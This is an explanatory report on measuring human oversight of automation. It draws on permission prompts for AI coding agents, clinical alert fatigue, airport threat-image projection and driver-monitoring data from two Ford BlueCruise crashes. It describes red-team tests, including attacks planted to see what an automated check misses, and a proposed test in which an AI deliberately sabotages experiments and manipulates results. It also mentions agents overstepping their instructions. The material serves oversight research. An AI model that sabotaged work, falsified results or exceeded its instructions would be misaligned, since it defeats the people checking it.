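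A smaller employer could have a second person re-examine a random sample of past decisions, which is one of the audits that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. But dangerous commands are so rare that a small sample will usually miss them. Operator A let through 2 dangerous commands among 970 approvals, and operator B let through 9. A random sample of 50 approvals has about a 10% chance of containing any of A's and a little under a 40% chance of containing any of B's. Reviewers will find more if they concentrate on risky commands, such as deletions or transfers of data out of the company, but they will then need to correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the overall rate.

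Even when somebody has labelled every case, there may be too few to estimate an operator's hit rate precisely. If an operator catches 8 of 10 dangerous commands, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Anthropic wanted to test its classifier on real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, but could gather only 52 from its own employees' work. A case could be collected only if the agent attempted something dangerous and an employee refused it or somebody flagged it afterwards. A hit rate based on such a collection would be too high, because the collection leaves out the faults that nobody noticed. Planting errors avoids this problem, since the employer knows the right answer in advance. Anthropic also ran an experiment of this kind with dangerous commands.

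### Signs that an operator has stopped checking

Mitchell and colleagues propose several patterns that an employer can look for without knowing which decisions were right:

- Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or the operator spends no longer on complex operations than on simple ones.
- The operator disagrees with the agent less often as time goes on, or as the work gets more complex.
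- The operator does not ask for more information when the stakes rise.

The paper proposes these signals but does not test how well any of them predicts missed errors. Each can also have an innocent explanation. People review faster with practice. They should disagree less if the agent improves, or if they learn to give it clearer instructions. An expert may leave a file unopened because they already know what is in it.

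Comparisons within one person's work are probably more informative than overall averages. If a developer spends two seconds each on a command that lists files and one that deletes a database, experience is not a very convincing explanation for the speed.

Disagreement is also a noisy measure. An operator who sees 300 prompts a week and rejects 3% of them rejects about 9. By chance alone, roughly one week in nine would have five or fewer rejections, so a manager who reacts to every low count will often be reacting to random variation. A single shift provides even less data. Every decision has a review time, so there are more of these to analyze, but a prompt left open over lunch looks like an hour of careful study. Medians are therefore safer than averages, and a long review time is weak evidence that the operator was reading the prompt.

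### Alert overrides in medicine

Clinicians were dismissing automated alerts years before coding agents existed, and one of the larger sets of logs comes from a network of health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, its software recorded how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to about 1.27 million reminders (to offer a vaccine, for example) and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used these logs to compare two explanations of why clinicians ignore alerts. The first is overload, in which people get so many alerts, and so many useless ones, that they can't pick out those that matter. The second is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

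The evidence favoured overload over desensitisation. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Only one of six newly introduced reminders showed the early peak and decline in acceptance that desensitisation predicts. It was a flu-vaccination reminder for older patients, and the researchers think acceptance fell because, later in the season, more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

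The number of patients a clinician saw per year made no measurable difference to how often they dismissed alerts. But a yearly count doesn't reflect daily workload, so clinicians may still dismiss more alerts on a busy afternoon.

The researchers also could not check by hand whether the dismissals were justified, because there were more than a million alerts. A doctor who dismisses the flu reminder, for example, may know something that isn't in the log. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, which could mean that they were ignoring real dangers or that the warnings were nearly worthless.

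Mitchell and colleagues cite this study when they propose tracking how acceptance changes with fatigue, but it supports their proposal only in part. Clinicians who received more alerts were less likely to accept them, which means they disagreed with the software more often, whereas Mitchell and colleagues expect tired users of agents to disagree less. The likely reason is that dismissal is the quickest way to get rid of a medical alert, while approval is the quickest way to get an agent moving again. An employer should therefore work out which response takes the least effort and watch for it becoming more frequent.

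Clinicians' accounts help explain what such logs leave out. In a 2026 interview study, *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that came at a bad moment, such as when they had opened a patient's chart to do something else. Most of the reminders in the New York study also appeared when clinicians opened a chart. Some participants in the interview study felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them, so asking people how tired of alerts they are may not reveal which alerts they ignore.

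*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from the same year, describes research in UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. This resembles the New York result, but the research relied partly on self-reports, and the nurses with more alerts may have had sicker patients.

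### Surveillance and Goodhart's law

Mitchell and colleagues warn of workplace surveillance, partly because an employer could use data collected to support oversight to evaluate workers' performance. They also warn about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

The two problems make each other worse. If a bad week in the log leads only to a rest break, an operator has little reason to manipulate the log. If it affects pay, the operator can wait ten seconds before each click, open files without reading them or reject a few harmless commands a day. Operator B could produce a reassuring log this way without catching any more dangerous commands, and the needless rejections would do some damage because they raise f. To score well on independently checked cases, however, an operator has to judge them correctly.

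Goodhart's law also applies to AI systems that learn from tired users' approvals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows more signs of fatigue. They would accept training on approvals only if someone audits the approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. Both checks require a log of each prompt's wording as well as the command.

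### Missing data in the BlueCruise crashes

All of these uses assume that the log exists and that somebody can read it. The two Ford crashes show why neither can be assumed. On 24 February 2024, in San Antonio, a Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at about 75 miles per hour and killed that car's driver. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another hit a stationary car at about 72 miles per hour, and two people died. The NTSB found no record that either the driver or the car braked or steered away before the impact.

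Each car had a module that was supposed to save what the sensors had detected, which warnings the car had issued and a few pictures of the road. The module in the San Antonio car saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but its hazard lights were flashing afterwards, and the NTSB could not determine why the data was missing. Without that data, nobody knows whether the sensors detected the stationary car or whether the collision warning went off.

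In Philadelphia the module did record the crash, but it was designed to keep only the two seconds before impact, with images of 120 by 160 pixels. Another car had swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before the crash. With only two seconds of data, investigators could not properly assess how that car had moved relative to the Ford, or whether its swerve had suddenly exposed the stopped vehicles.

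Other recorders filled some of the gaps. In both cars, the airbag computer and a separate driver-monitoring computer saved data from the last five seconds before the crash, including where the driver seemed to be looking. Ford also collected data wirelessly. One programme recorded continuously on approved highways, but its data stopped five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash and included none of the Philadelphia trip. Another sent a few values whenever the driver-monitoring system changed state, and its last entries came 6 and 23 seconds before the two impacts. An employer who may need evidence after an accident should probably keep at least two records that don't depend on the same device.

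A recorder designed for accidents is not much use for continuous monitoring. The driver-monitoring computer saved data only after a trigger such as an airbag deployment, sharp braking by the driver or automatic emergency braking. Its files don't cover the same driver's uneventful trips, so they can't show whether the driver's behaviour in the last five seconds was unusual.

The police could retrieve the airbag data themselves, but investigators needed Ford to extract and decrypt the other files, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver-monitoring system. The NTSB concluded that without this help, neither it nor the police could have established even that BlueCruise was on. Investigators therefore depended on the company whose product they were investigating. Ford cooperated, but it had also chosen what to record, because no federal rule required data on this kind of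 automation. The Philadelphia driver was going 72 miles per hour in a 45-mile-per-hour work zone, but none of Ford's recorders saved the speed limit that the car had detected.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted it. The wireless programmes that tracked BlueCruise and its drivers did not transmit whether the airbags had gone off, so Ford collected data on how people supervised its system but had no reliable way to notice when that supervision failed.

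The NTSB has asked the US road-safety regulator to require new cars of this type to notify their makers of serious crashes. It also wants the cars to record when the automation was available, when it was on or would not switch on, which alerts the driver received and which systems had faults. This recording requirement would make data from different manufacturers easier to compare. It would not have saved the San Antonio data on its own, because the module was already designed to record much of it.

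## Planted errors as a test during real work

Real faults are rare and some are never found, so an employer may plant known ones and count how many the operator catches. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries" and suggest that missing one should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for more than twenty years, and most of the evidence on how well the method works comes from airport screening. Evidence from work with AI agents is newer and comes from experiments, some of them small.

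### Threat image projection

Many airports use a technique called threat image projection. Software in the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the screener's view of a real passenger's bag. Airports do this to between 1% and 4% of bags.

A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, the software removes it and the screener has to check the bag again, since it could also contain a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. A screener who doesn't react to a projected threat in time gets a message saying they missed it. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes all three messages.

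Screeners log in with a personal ID, so the software can keep a score for each of them. Airports often compile these scores every six months. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set minimum, and many airports then require them to pass an image test before they return to the X-ray monitor. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

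Projected threats are supposed to improve screeners' work as well as measure it. They make threats appear more often, because people are worse at finding things they almost never see, and they give screeners feedback they otherwise hardly get on whether they would catch a bomb. The data can also show when detection gets worse. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) summarises a four-month field study in which screeners worked for up to an hour at a time. Their hit rate fell over the session only when they had many images to check per minute.

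### How many planted errors a fair score needs

A screener can score higher than a colleague by being better at the job or by getting easier pictures. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tried to separate the two at a European airport, where 728 screeners saw 1,199,838 projected threats between July 2015 and June 2019. The researchers used the standard definition of reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

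reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance).

Reliability ranges from 0, when the scores reflect only luck, to 1, when luck plays no part. To estimate it, the researchers randomly split each screener's results in half and calculated how closely the two hit rates agreed across all screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the estimates.

More test items make luck matter less. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much:

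r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁),

where r₁ is the reliability of the existing test, k is how many times longer the new test is, and r₂ is the new test's reliability. In the first half-year of the airport data, 93 projected threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7. Setting r₂ to 0.8 gives a k of about 1.7, so the airport would need about 160 threats per screener. For 0.9 it would need almost four times the original number, or about 360.

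The formula assumes that the added items test the same thing as the old ones. That assumption was doubtful here, because each projected threat appears in a different bag at a random position, but the formula's predictions matched the measured reliabilities well.

Testing specialists usually recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for comparing groups or for a first indication of who may be struggling. If a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats gave a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%. A supervisor can therefore use results from 100 threats to decide whom to look at more closely, but they are a weak basis for a penalty. At this airport's projection rate of 2.9%, a screener has to check about 3,400 bags to see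 100 projected threats.

By the last half-year, reaching 0.7 took 189 threats per screener and reaching 0.9 took 728, which was more than any screener saw. The average hit rate had risen, and when almost all screeners catch almost every threat, their scores no longer separate the good from the very good. The screeners may have improved or come to recognize the pictures. The airport's two libraries held about 2,000 pictures in total, showing at most about 500 objects from four angles each. The average screener saw 345 projected threats per half-year, and so probably saw many of those objects more than once a year. The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest pictures when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

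Reliability depends on how much people differ, so it doesn't directly show how exactly a test measures one person. For that, an employer needs a confidence interval. An operator who catches 8 of 10 planted errors has a hit rate of 80%, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 94%. If the same operator catches 80 of 100, the interval is 71% to 87%. (These figures use Wilson's method. The wider range of 44% to 97% in the section on logs comes from the more cautious "exact" method.)

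Few operators of AI systems will see 100 planted errors quickly. A developer who answers 300 prompts a week, 3% of them planted, sees 9 planted errors a week and takes about 11 weeks to reach 100. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a developer who catches 80% of planted errors from one who catches 70%, an employer needs about 290 for each developer, which would take more than seven months. Ten such developers together reach 100 in little over a week. Planted errors are therefore much better suited to showing that a team's supervision of AI has got worse than to ranking its members.

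### Whether scores reflect real detection

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting projected pictures rather than real items. To check this, Buser and colleagues compared screeners' projection scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which the airport recruited people to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint hidden in cabin baggage. Screeners who were better at catching projected threats also caught more of the smuggled items. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in the projection score. If a screener with the average detection rate of 79% scored one standard deviation higher, the expected rate would be about 85%.

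The comparison used each screener's scores from the six months before and after the covert test, so it shows that the scores and the test results are correlated, but not that past scores predict later ones. The data also come from a single airport. An earlier study that the paper cites found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

Projected threats often look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 airport screeners rate 600 X-ray images containing projected threats. The screeners saw artefacts in 24% of the images, such as a threat that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle among neatly packed items. They considered the scenario unrealistic in 26%, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. They found at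 least one of these problems in 34%.

Screeners who recognise artefacts may start looking for those instead of weapons. The figures may overstate how often this happens, though, because the raters had first spent an hour learning what artefacts look like. When asked simply whether the threat looked artificial, they agreed for only 14% of the pictures.

Riz à Porta and colleagues think that projected threats are still useful for comparing screeners, but that the hit rate probably overstates the share of real threats a screener would find. The covert tests support both points, since screeners caught a smaller share of smuggled items than of projected ones. An employer should therefore not assume that an operator who catches 90% of planted errors will catch 90% of real ones.

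Realism depended mostly on where the threat appeared. Problems occurred in 8% of pictures with a threat inside a bag and 65% of those with a threat among loose items in a tray. The researchers recommend putting more threats in bags but keeping some in trays, because screeners might otherwise stop paying attention to trays.

Projected threats also can't replace covert tests. They don't test manual searches or pat-downs, and a screener who has only ever seen projected threats may assume that a bag is harmless when the screen says nothing was projected. That message means that any weapon in the image is real. A developer who has caught ten planted commands could make the same mistake with a real one, so employers should train operators to treat "this was not a test" as an alarm.

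### Less able or more reluctant

The airport's scores include only hits. The software also counted how often screeners stopped bags without a projected threat, but many of those bags contained a large bottle of liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray, so the count is a poor measure of false alarms. Without a false alarm rate, an employer can't calculate sensitivity (d′, or z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)), and so can't tell an operator who has trouble seeing faults from one who is reluctant to report them.

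Suppose one screener catches 80% of threats and wrongly stops 5% of harmless bags, while another catches 50% and wrongly stops 0.5%. The first has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. The second has a d′ of 0 + 2.58, or about 2.6. By this measure the second screener is just as able but wants more evidence before stopping a bag. A course on recognising bombs would not address that. It would probably help more to make stopping a bag easier, or to stop penalising screeners for slow queues.

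In 10,000 bags of which 100 contain a threat, the first screener finds 30 more threats than the second but also stops about 445 more harmless bags, or about 15 needless searches for each extra threat. That is worthwhile when the threats are bombs, but an operator who flags fewer items, like the second screener, might be better when faults are cheap to repair.

The conclusion that both screeners are equally able depends on an assumption. In the usual theory, the evidence for a threat varies as much among harmless bags as among dangerous ones. Buser explains that several studies of X-ray search have cast doubt on this and that another measure, dₐ, fits better:

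dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s·z(false alarm rate)].

When s = 1, dₐ equals d′, but the X-ray studies suggest an s of about 0.6. That gives the first screener a dₐ of about 2.2 and the second about 1.9, so the second may be somewhat less able. The 0.6 value may not hold for code or medical scans. If an employer has no evidence on s, it is safer to report the hit rate and false alarm rate separately than to combine them into one figure.

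Planting harmless items as well as faults lets testers measure the false alarm rate, which planted faults alone can't provide. Airports can do this with complete stored pictures of bags, some with a threat and some without. Staff can check these pictures in advance and throw out the unrealistic ones. The method works only where screeners can't see the actual bags, because otherwise they would notice that the picture on the monitor doesn't match the luggage on the belt.

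As faults become rarer, people also demand more evidence before they report one, so their hit rate falls. Projecting threats onto 3% of bags counteracts this, and should also make screeners more willing to flag real weapons that look like the projected ones. The planted errors therefore change the performance they measure. An airport that switched off the projections would probably lose some of this benefit, and would also lose the data that could reveal the decline. Scores also can't be compared between workplaces that plant errors at very different rates.

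### The dangerous-command experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of this kind with an AI agent. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They used Claude Code in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

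The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped about 5%. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The 13.6% figure is a fairly precise estimate for the whole group, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%, but it can't be used to judge any one tester because each saw only one dangerous command. For the same reason, the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Approval fatigue is a plausible explanation for the fall, but showing it properly would require randomizing when the dangerous prompt appears and accounting for testers whose sessions ended early. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor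 chose when to show the prompt.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. The code wasn't the testers' own, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted, and those who realised this had little reason to object. People guarding their own work may do better. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were obviously dangerous, which should have made the task easier than real work. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

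The lack of false alarm rates is a more serious gap. The announcement doesn't report how many sound commands the testers refused or how many auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. Gusto, a payroll company and customer, reported at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, but that figure includes justified blocks.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Adding the testers' check to auto mode would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If an automated check came before the operator, as discussed earlier, and passed on only the few borderline commands, people might read them more carefully, but this experiment didn't test that arrangement.

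In a blog post the next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe, but noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that it resists instructions hidden in web pages and files. He would rather run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm, which would make both kinds of check less important.

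The new default applied to the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already set a different one. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers still had to turn on auto mode themselves, though Anthropic planned to extend the default to them. In late October, the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions and the VS Code editor.

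Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, where mistakes do the most damage. The experiment gives little reason to trust a person who does this by answering more permission prompts. Studying five major changes a week is a different job, so it needs a separate test.

Planted errors can also test the automated check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode would miss. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks and kept others back so that the company couldn't tune the check to the test. After Anthropic's changes, the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Airports that leave the same pictures in their libraries for years lose the safeguard of unseen test material.

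### Hidden faults in finished code

Faults in finished work are usually harder to find than a dangerous command, which fits on one line and is obvious to anyone who reads it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six small programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault but still passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. The participants had been told beforehand that those checks covered only the basics.

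They found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% for one task to 75% for another, so an employer could make the same team look good or bad by choosing which faults to plant. Scores are comparable over time only if the mix of easy and hard faults stays the same.

Asking operators how sure they are is no substitute for planting errors. In 79% of the missed cases, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. A new display for checking an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A company that chose a display by asking its staff would probably have bought that one. Testing displays with planted errors is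 a better way to choose, and it evaluates the display rather than the staff.

Seeing an obvious failure seems to make people more alert, though perhaps only briefly. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task immediately before had an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases come from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, an employer that plants errors close together will test operators when they are most alert and overestimate how many errors they usually catch. Planting errors at random intervals, with some long gaps, would give a more accurate estimate.

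Feedback may have a more lasting effect. Participants caught 10 of 36 hidden faults in the first three tasks. They caught 18 of 35 in the last three, after Dissanayake and colleagues had shown them how their earlier solutions did. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback. Participants' average confidence hardly changed.

### Trust, secrecy and safe removal

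Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate. Projected threats mostly avoid this problem because a gun in a suitcase isn't the X-ray machine's mistake, but an error planted in an AI's work looks like the AI's own. If an agent gets 1% of its commands wrong and the employer plants errors in another 3%, the developer sees an agent that seems to be wrong 4% of the time, and may start refusing sound commands. Telling the developer about each planted error right after the decision lets them distinguish planted errors from the agent's own. The airport studies can't show whether that is enough, so an employer should watch whether the false alarm rate rises after planting begins.

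An employer can announce the programme, the approximate rate of planted errors and the consequences of a miss, and keep only the individual items secret. The screeners in the airport study knew that their employer was testing them with projected threats, but not which bags would contain one. Nobody had told Anthropic's testers what their study measured. That can work for a single session with strangers, but among permanent staff, the first person to come across a planted command will tell the others, and they may resent having learned of it that way.

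The employer must also be able to withdraw the planted error before it does harm. At an airport, the threat exists only on the monitor, so a miss puts nothing dangerous on the plane. In Anthropic's experiment, the vendor likewise changed only the words on the screen, so approving them ran nothing harmful. Employers who test people on permission prompts can do the same. They should also show the developer the agent's original command once the planted one is gone, just as screeners look at the bag again. Otherwise, no one would review the real command.

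Planted faults are harder to remove from finished work. If a developer misses one in a program, the agent may build on it within minutes, and colleagues may copy the file. A false finding on a real patient's head scan could lead to treatment before anybody withdraws it. Mixing in complete past cases with known answers is safer for such work, as airports can do with stored pictures of whole bags. But the clinician then spends time on a patient who isn't waiting for a result, and the hospital must ensure that nobody files the result under a living patient's name.

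Some faults are too dangerous to plant in live work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a test for organisations that use AI to do AI research. In a sealed copy of the normal working environment, an AI system is instructed to sabotage experiments, insert hidden weaknesses or manipulate test results. The organisation then reports the percentage of these actions that its oversight catches, overall and by type of task. The paper acknowledges that a controlled experiment doesn't quite measure how much oversight happens in real work. Staff who know they are in the sealed copy may check more or less carefully than usual.

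Whichever method an employer uses, it needs a list of every planted item, kept hidden from operators, and a program that automatically removes missed items after a fixed time. If the company trains its AI on operators' decisions, it can also use the list to exclude any planted errors they approved, which would otherwise enter the training data as examples of good work.

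## Cameras that track attention in real time

Planted errors suit work in which the operator judges each item. The driver of a partly automated car may go twenty minutes without making a decision, and a false obstacle on a highway would be dangerous. Manufacturers therefore try to measure the driver's attention directly, increasingly with a camera aimed at the face.

### From image to warning

A driver monitoring system consists of a camera, software that estimates where the driver is looking, and rules for when to give a warning. Many of these cameras use infrared light, so they can record a face in the dark without dazzling the driver. In each image, the software locates the head and eyes, estimates which way they point and assigns that direction to a zone, such as the windscreen or the touchscreen. A timer runs while the driver looks at the wrong zone. When the timer reaches a limit, the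 car warns the driver, with stronger warnings if they still don't look up.

The NTSB report on the two BlueCruise crashes describes how Ford set up these steps in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. The camera sits on top of the steering column, and the system counts the driver as attentive only when they look toward the windscreen. If the driver looks elsewhere for five seconds straight, the car shows a message on the instrument panel and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the message comes first and the chime follows three seconds later. The car then gives a continuous sound and a warning that the driver can feel. If none of these warnings works, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane lines.

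The software's estimate of gaze direction can be off by up to 4.1 degrees. At the lower edge of the windscreen, about 36 inches from the driver's eyes, that error amounts to 2.6 inches, which is small enough to tell the windscreen from the touchscreen. At 100 metres, it amounts to about 7 metres, or roughly two lanes. The system can therefore show that the driver is facing the road, but not that the driver is looking at a particular car.

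Ford designed this system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate feature infers drowsiness from variations in steering, but it works only while the driver is steering, so no system is designed to detect drowsiness while BlueCruise steers.

### The steering-wheel sensors that came first

Earlier systems checked for the driver's hands by measuring torque, the twisting force that hands put on the steering wheel, and gave a warning when they had detected none for a while. Ford still uses this method, together with the camera, in BlueCruise's hands-on mode. The first warning comes after 15 seconds, by which time a car at 70 mph has travelled more than a quarter of a mile.

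Torque is a poor measure of attention because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, or watch the road with both hands in their lap. The driver in the San Antonio crash was responsive by this measure. More than five minutes before the crash, his car twice prompted him to put his hands on the wheel, and both times the sensor detected them within two seconds.

The sensor can also miss hands that rest too lightly on the wheel. In an earlier crash in Williston, Florida, according to the NTSB, Tesla's Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected torque for a total of 25 seconds. One would expect so little torque from a driver who had stopped supervising the car, but a driver who watched the road and barely touched the wheel could produce the same figure.

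In a study of everyday driving that the NTSB cites, drivers using a hands-on system got a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Drivers who get warnings that often may learn to nudge the wheel without thinking, much as developers learn to click "approve". Six manufacturers relied only on steering-wheel torque to monitor attention, and the NTSB has asked them to develop a better method. It considers five of their responses acceptable and one unacceptable.

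### San Antonio and the timer that kept resetting

On the evening of the San Antonio crash, the Ford's driver was heading home to Houston, following directions on the touchscreen to a charging station. A Honda was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10, probably with at least some of its rear lights on. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver came upon it shortly before the Ford did, changed lanes quickly and missed it.

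Avoiding the Honda depended on the driver, because the Ford was unlikely to stop by itself. Its cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because Ford worried that the car might brake suddenly for signs and bridges that the sensors had mistaken for stopped cars. Emergency braking was switched on, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current sensors to identify a stationary car confidently enough at that speed and at night.

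In the last five seconds, he looked at the touchscreen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, a total of one second. (Another passage of the NTSB report gives the total as 0.4 seconds, which does not match its own list of glances.) The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

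It did so because the five-second timer restarted whenever the software detected a look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds. (After a warning for looking as far away as the floor, the system required a longer look back at the road.) His longest look away in those five seconds was 1.6 seconds, so the timer never came close to five seconds.

Such short looks are rarely enough to recognise an unexpected hazard. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, people could judge 80% of the clips correctly after less than half a second. When only 1% contained one, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. As in baggage screening, people are most likely to miss things that rarely appear, and a stationary car on an open highway is very rare.

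The length of each look away matters too. In a driving simulator, Horrey and Wickens tested how drivers responded to a hazard that appeared just after they looked back at the road. When drivers had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds on average to respond and had no collisions. When they had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and collided more often. These drivers were steering themselves, so drivers who have handed over the steering may well be slower.

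The San Antonio driver received two warnings with a chime, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after looking away for at least five seconds. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. At the second warning, the Honda was nearly 900 feet ahead, which left enough room to change lanes or stop. He presumably looked up, because doing so ends the warning, but three seconds later he was looking at the touchscreen again. According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he said he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He had an obvious reason to say so, but he may have believed it.

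### Timers that add up glances

A system can catch this pattern by adding up the time the driver spends looking away. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings of new cars, requires this for its top rating. The NTSB lists the limits from version 1.1 of Euro NCAP's protocol, dated October 2025, and compares them with what Ford's system did.

| | Ford's 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP, version 1.1 |
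|---|---|---|
| Single long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected when they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone in the driver's hand | Not detected | Detected in specified positions |

Suppose a driver repeatedly looks at the touchscreen for 1.6 seconds and then at the road for 0.4 seconds. A continuous timer with a five-second limit never gets past 1.6 seconds, so the driver could do this for an hour without a warning. A timer that adds up glances gains 1.6 seconds in every two-second cycle and reaches its ten-second limit after about 12 seconds.

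The two-second reset is meant to spare drivers who look away for good reasons. A driver who checks a mirror for a second and then watches the road for three seconds clears the count each time. Drivers reach the limit only if they keep looking away without watching the road for two full seconds.

It is less clear whether an accumulating timer would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The driver looked away for more than ten of the last 30 seconds, but the surviving data doesn't show whether he also looked at the road for two seconds, which would have reset the count. If he did so after the second warning, the timer could not have reached ten seconds again before impact. Euro NCAP's limit for a single look would have moved the second warning from eight seconds before impact to at least ten, but eight seconds was already enough for a driver who kept looking at the road. A warning that continued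 until he had watched the road for two seconds might have helped more than an earlier one.

### Philadelphia and a phone in the line of sight

In the Philadelphia crash, the 23-year-old driver of the Ford appeared to be looking in the right direction. At 3:16 in the morning, a Prius was broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of an Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford's driver had been drinking. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. She was also speeding through a work zone, which cut the time the Elantra could have been in clear view from nearly eight seconds at the speed limit to about five. Another car may have blocked part of that view.

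Twenty-six seconds before impact, her car warned her to look at the road. For the last five seconds, its camera system classified her as looking at the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a still image that the same camera saved two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object that resembles a phone. Her phone records show no call or message at the time, but they don't cover most apps, and the police could not download the phone's data. The NTSB therefore says only that phone use was likely.

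In November 2024, NTSB investigators tested whether the system could have mistaken looking at a phone for looking at the road. At a Ford site in Michigan, they put a man in a parked Mach-E and adjusted the seat, the steering wheel and his posture until the camera's picture matched the image from the crash. He looked in turn at markers on the windscreen and just below it, and at either a marker on top of the steering wheel or a phone held upright or sideways. The investigators noted how the software classified each look.

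When he looked at the phone, the software classified his gaze as on the windscreen, whichever way he held the phone. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, the software correctly classified his gaze as on the instruments. It also classified his gaze correctly when he looked at the markers on and just below the windscreen, except for one of the lower markers when the phone was sideways. He had to move his head a lot to see that marker, and the classification switched back and forth.

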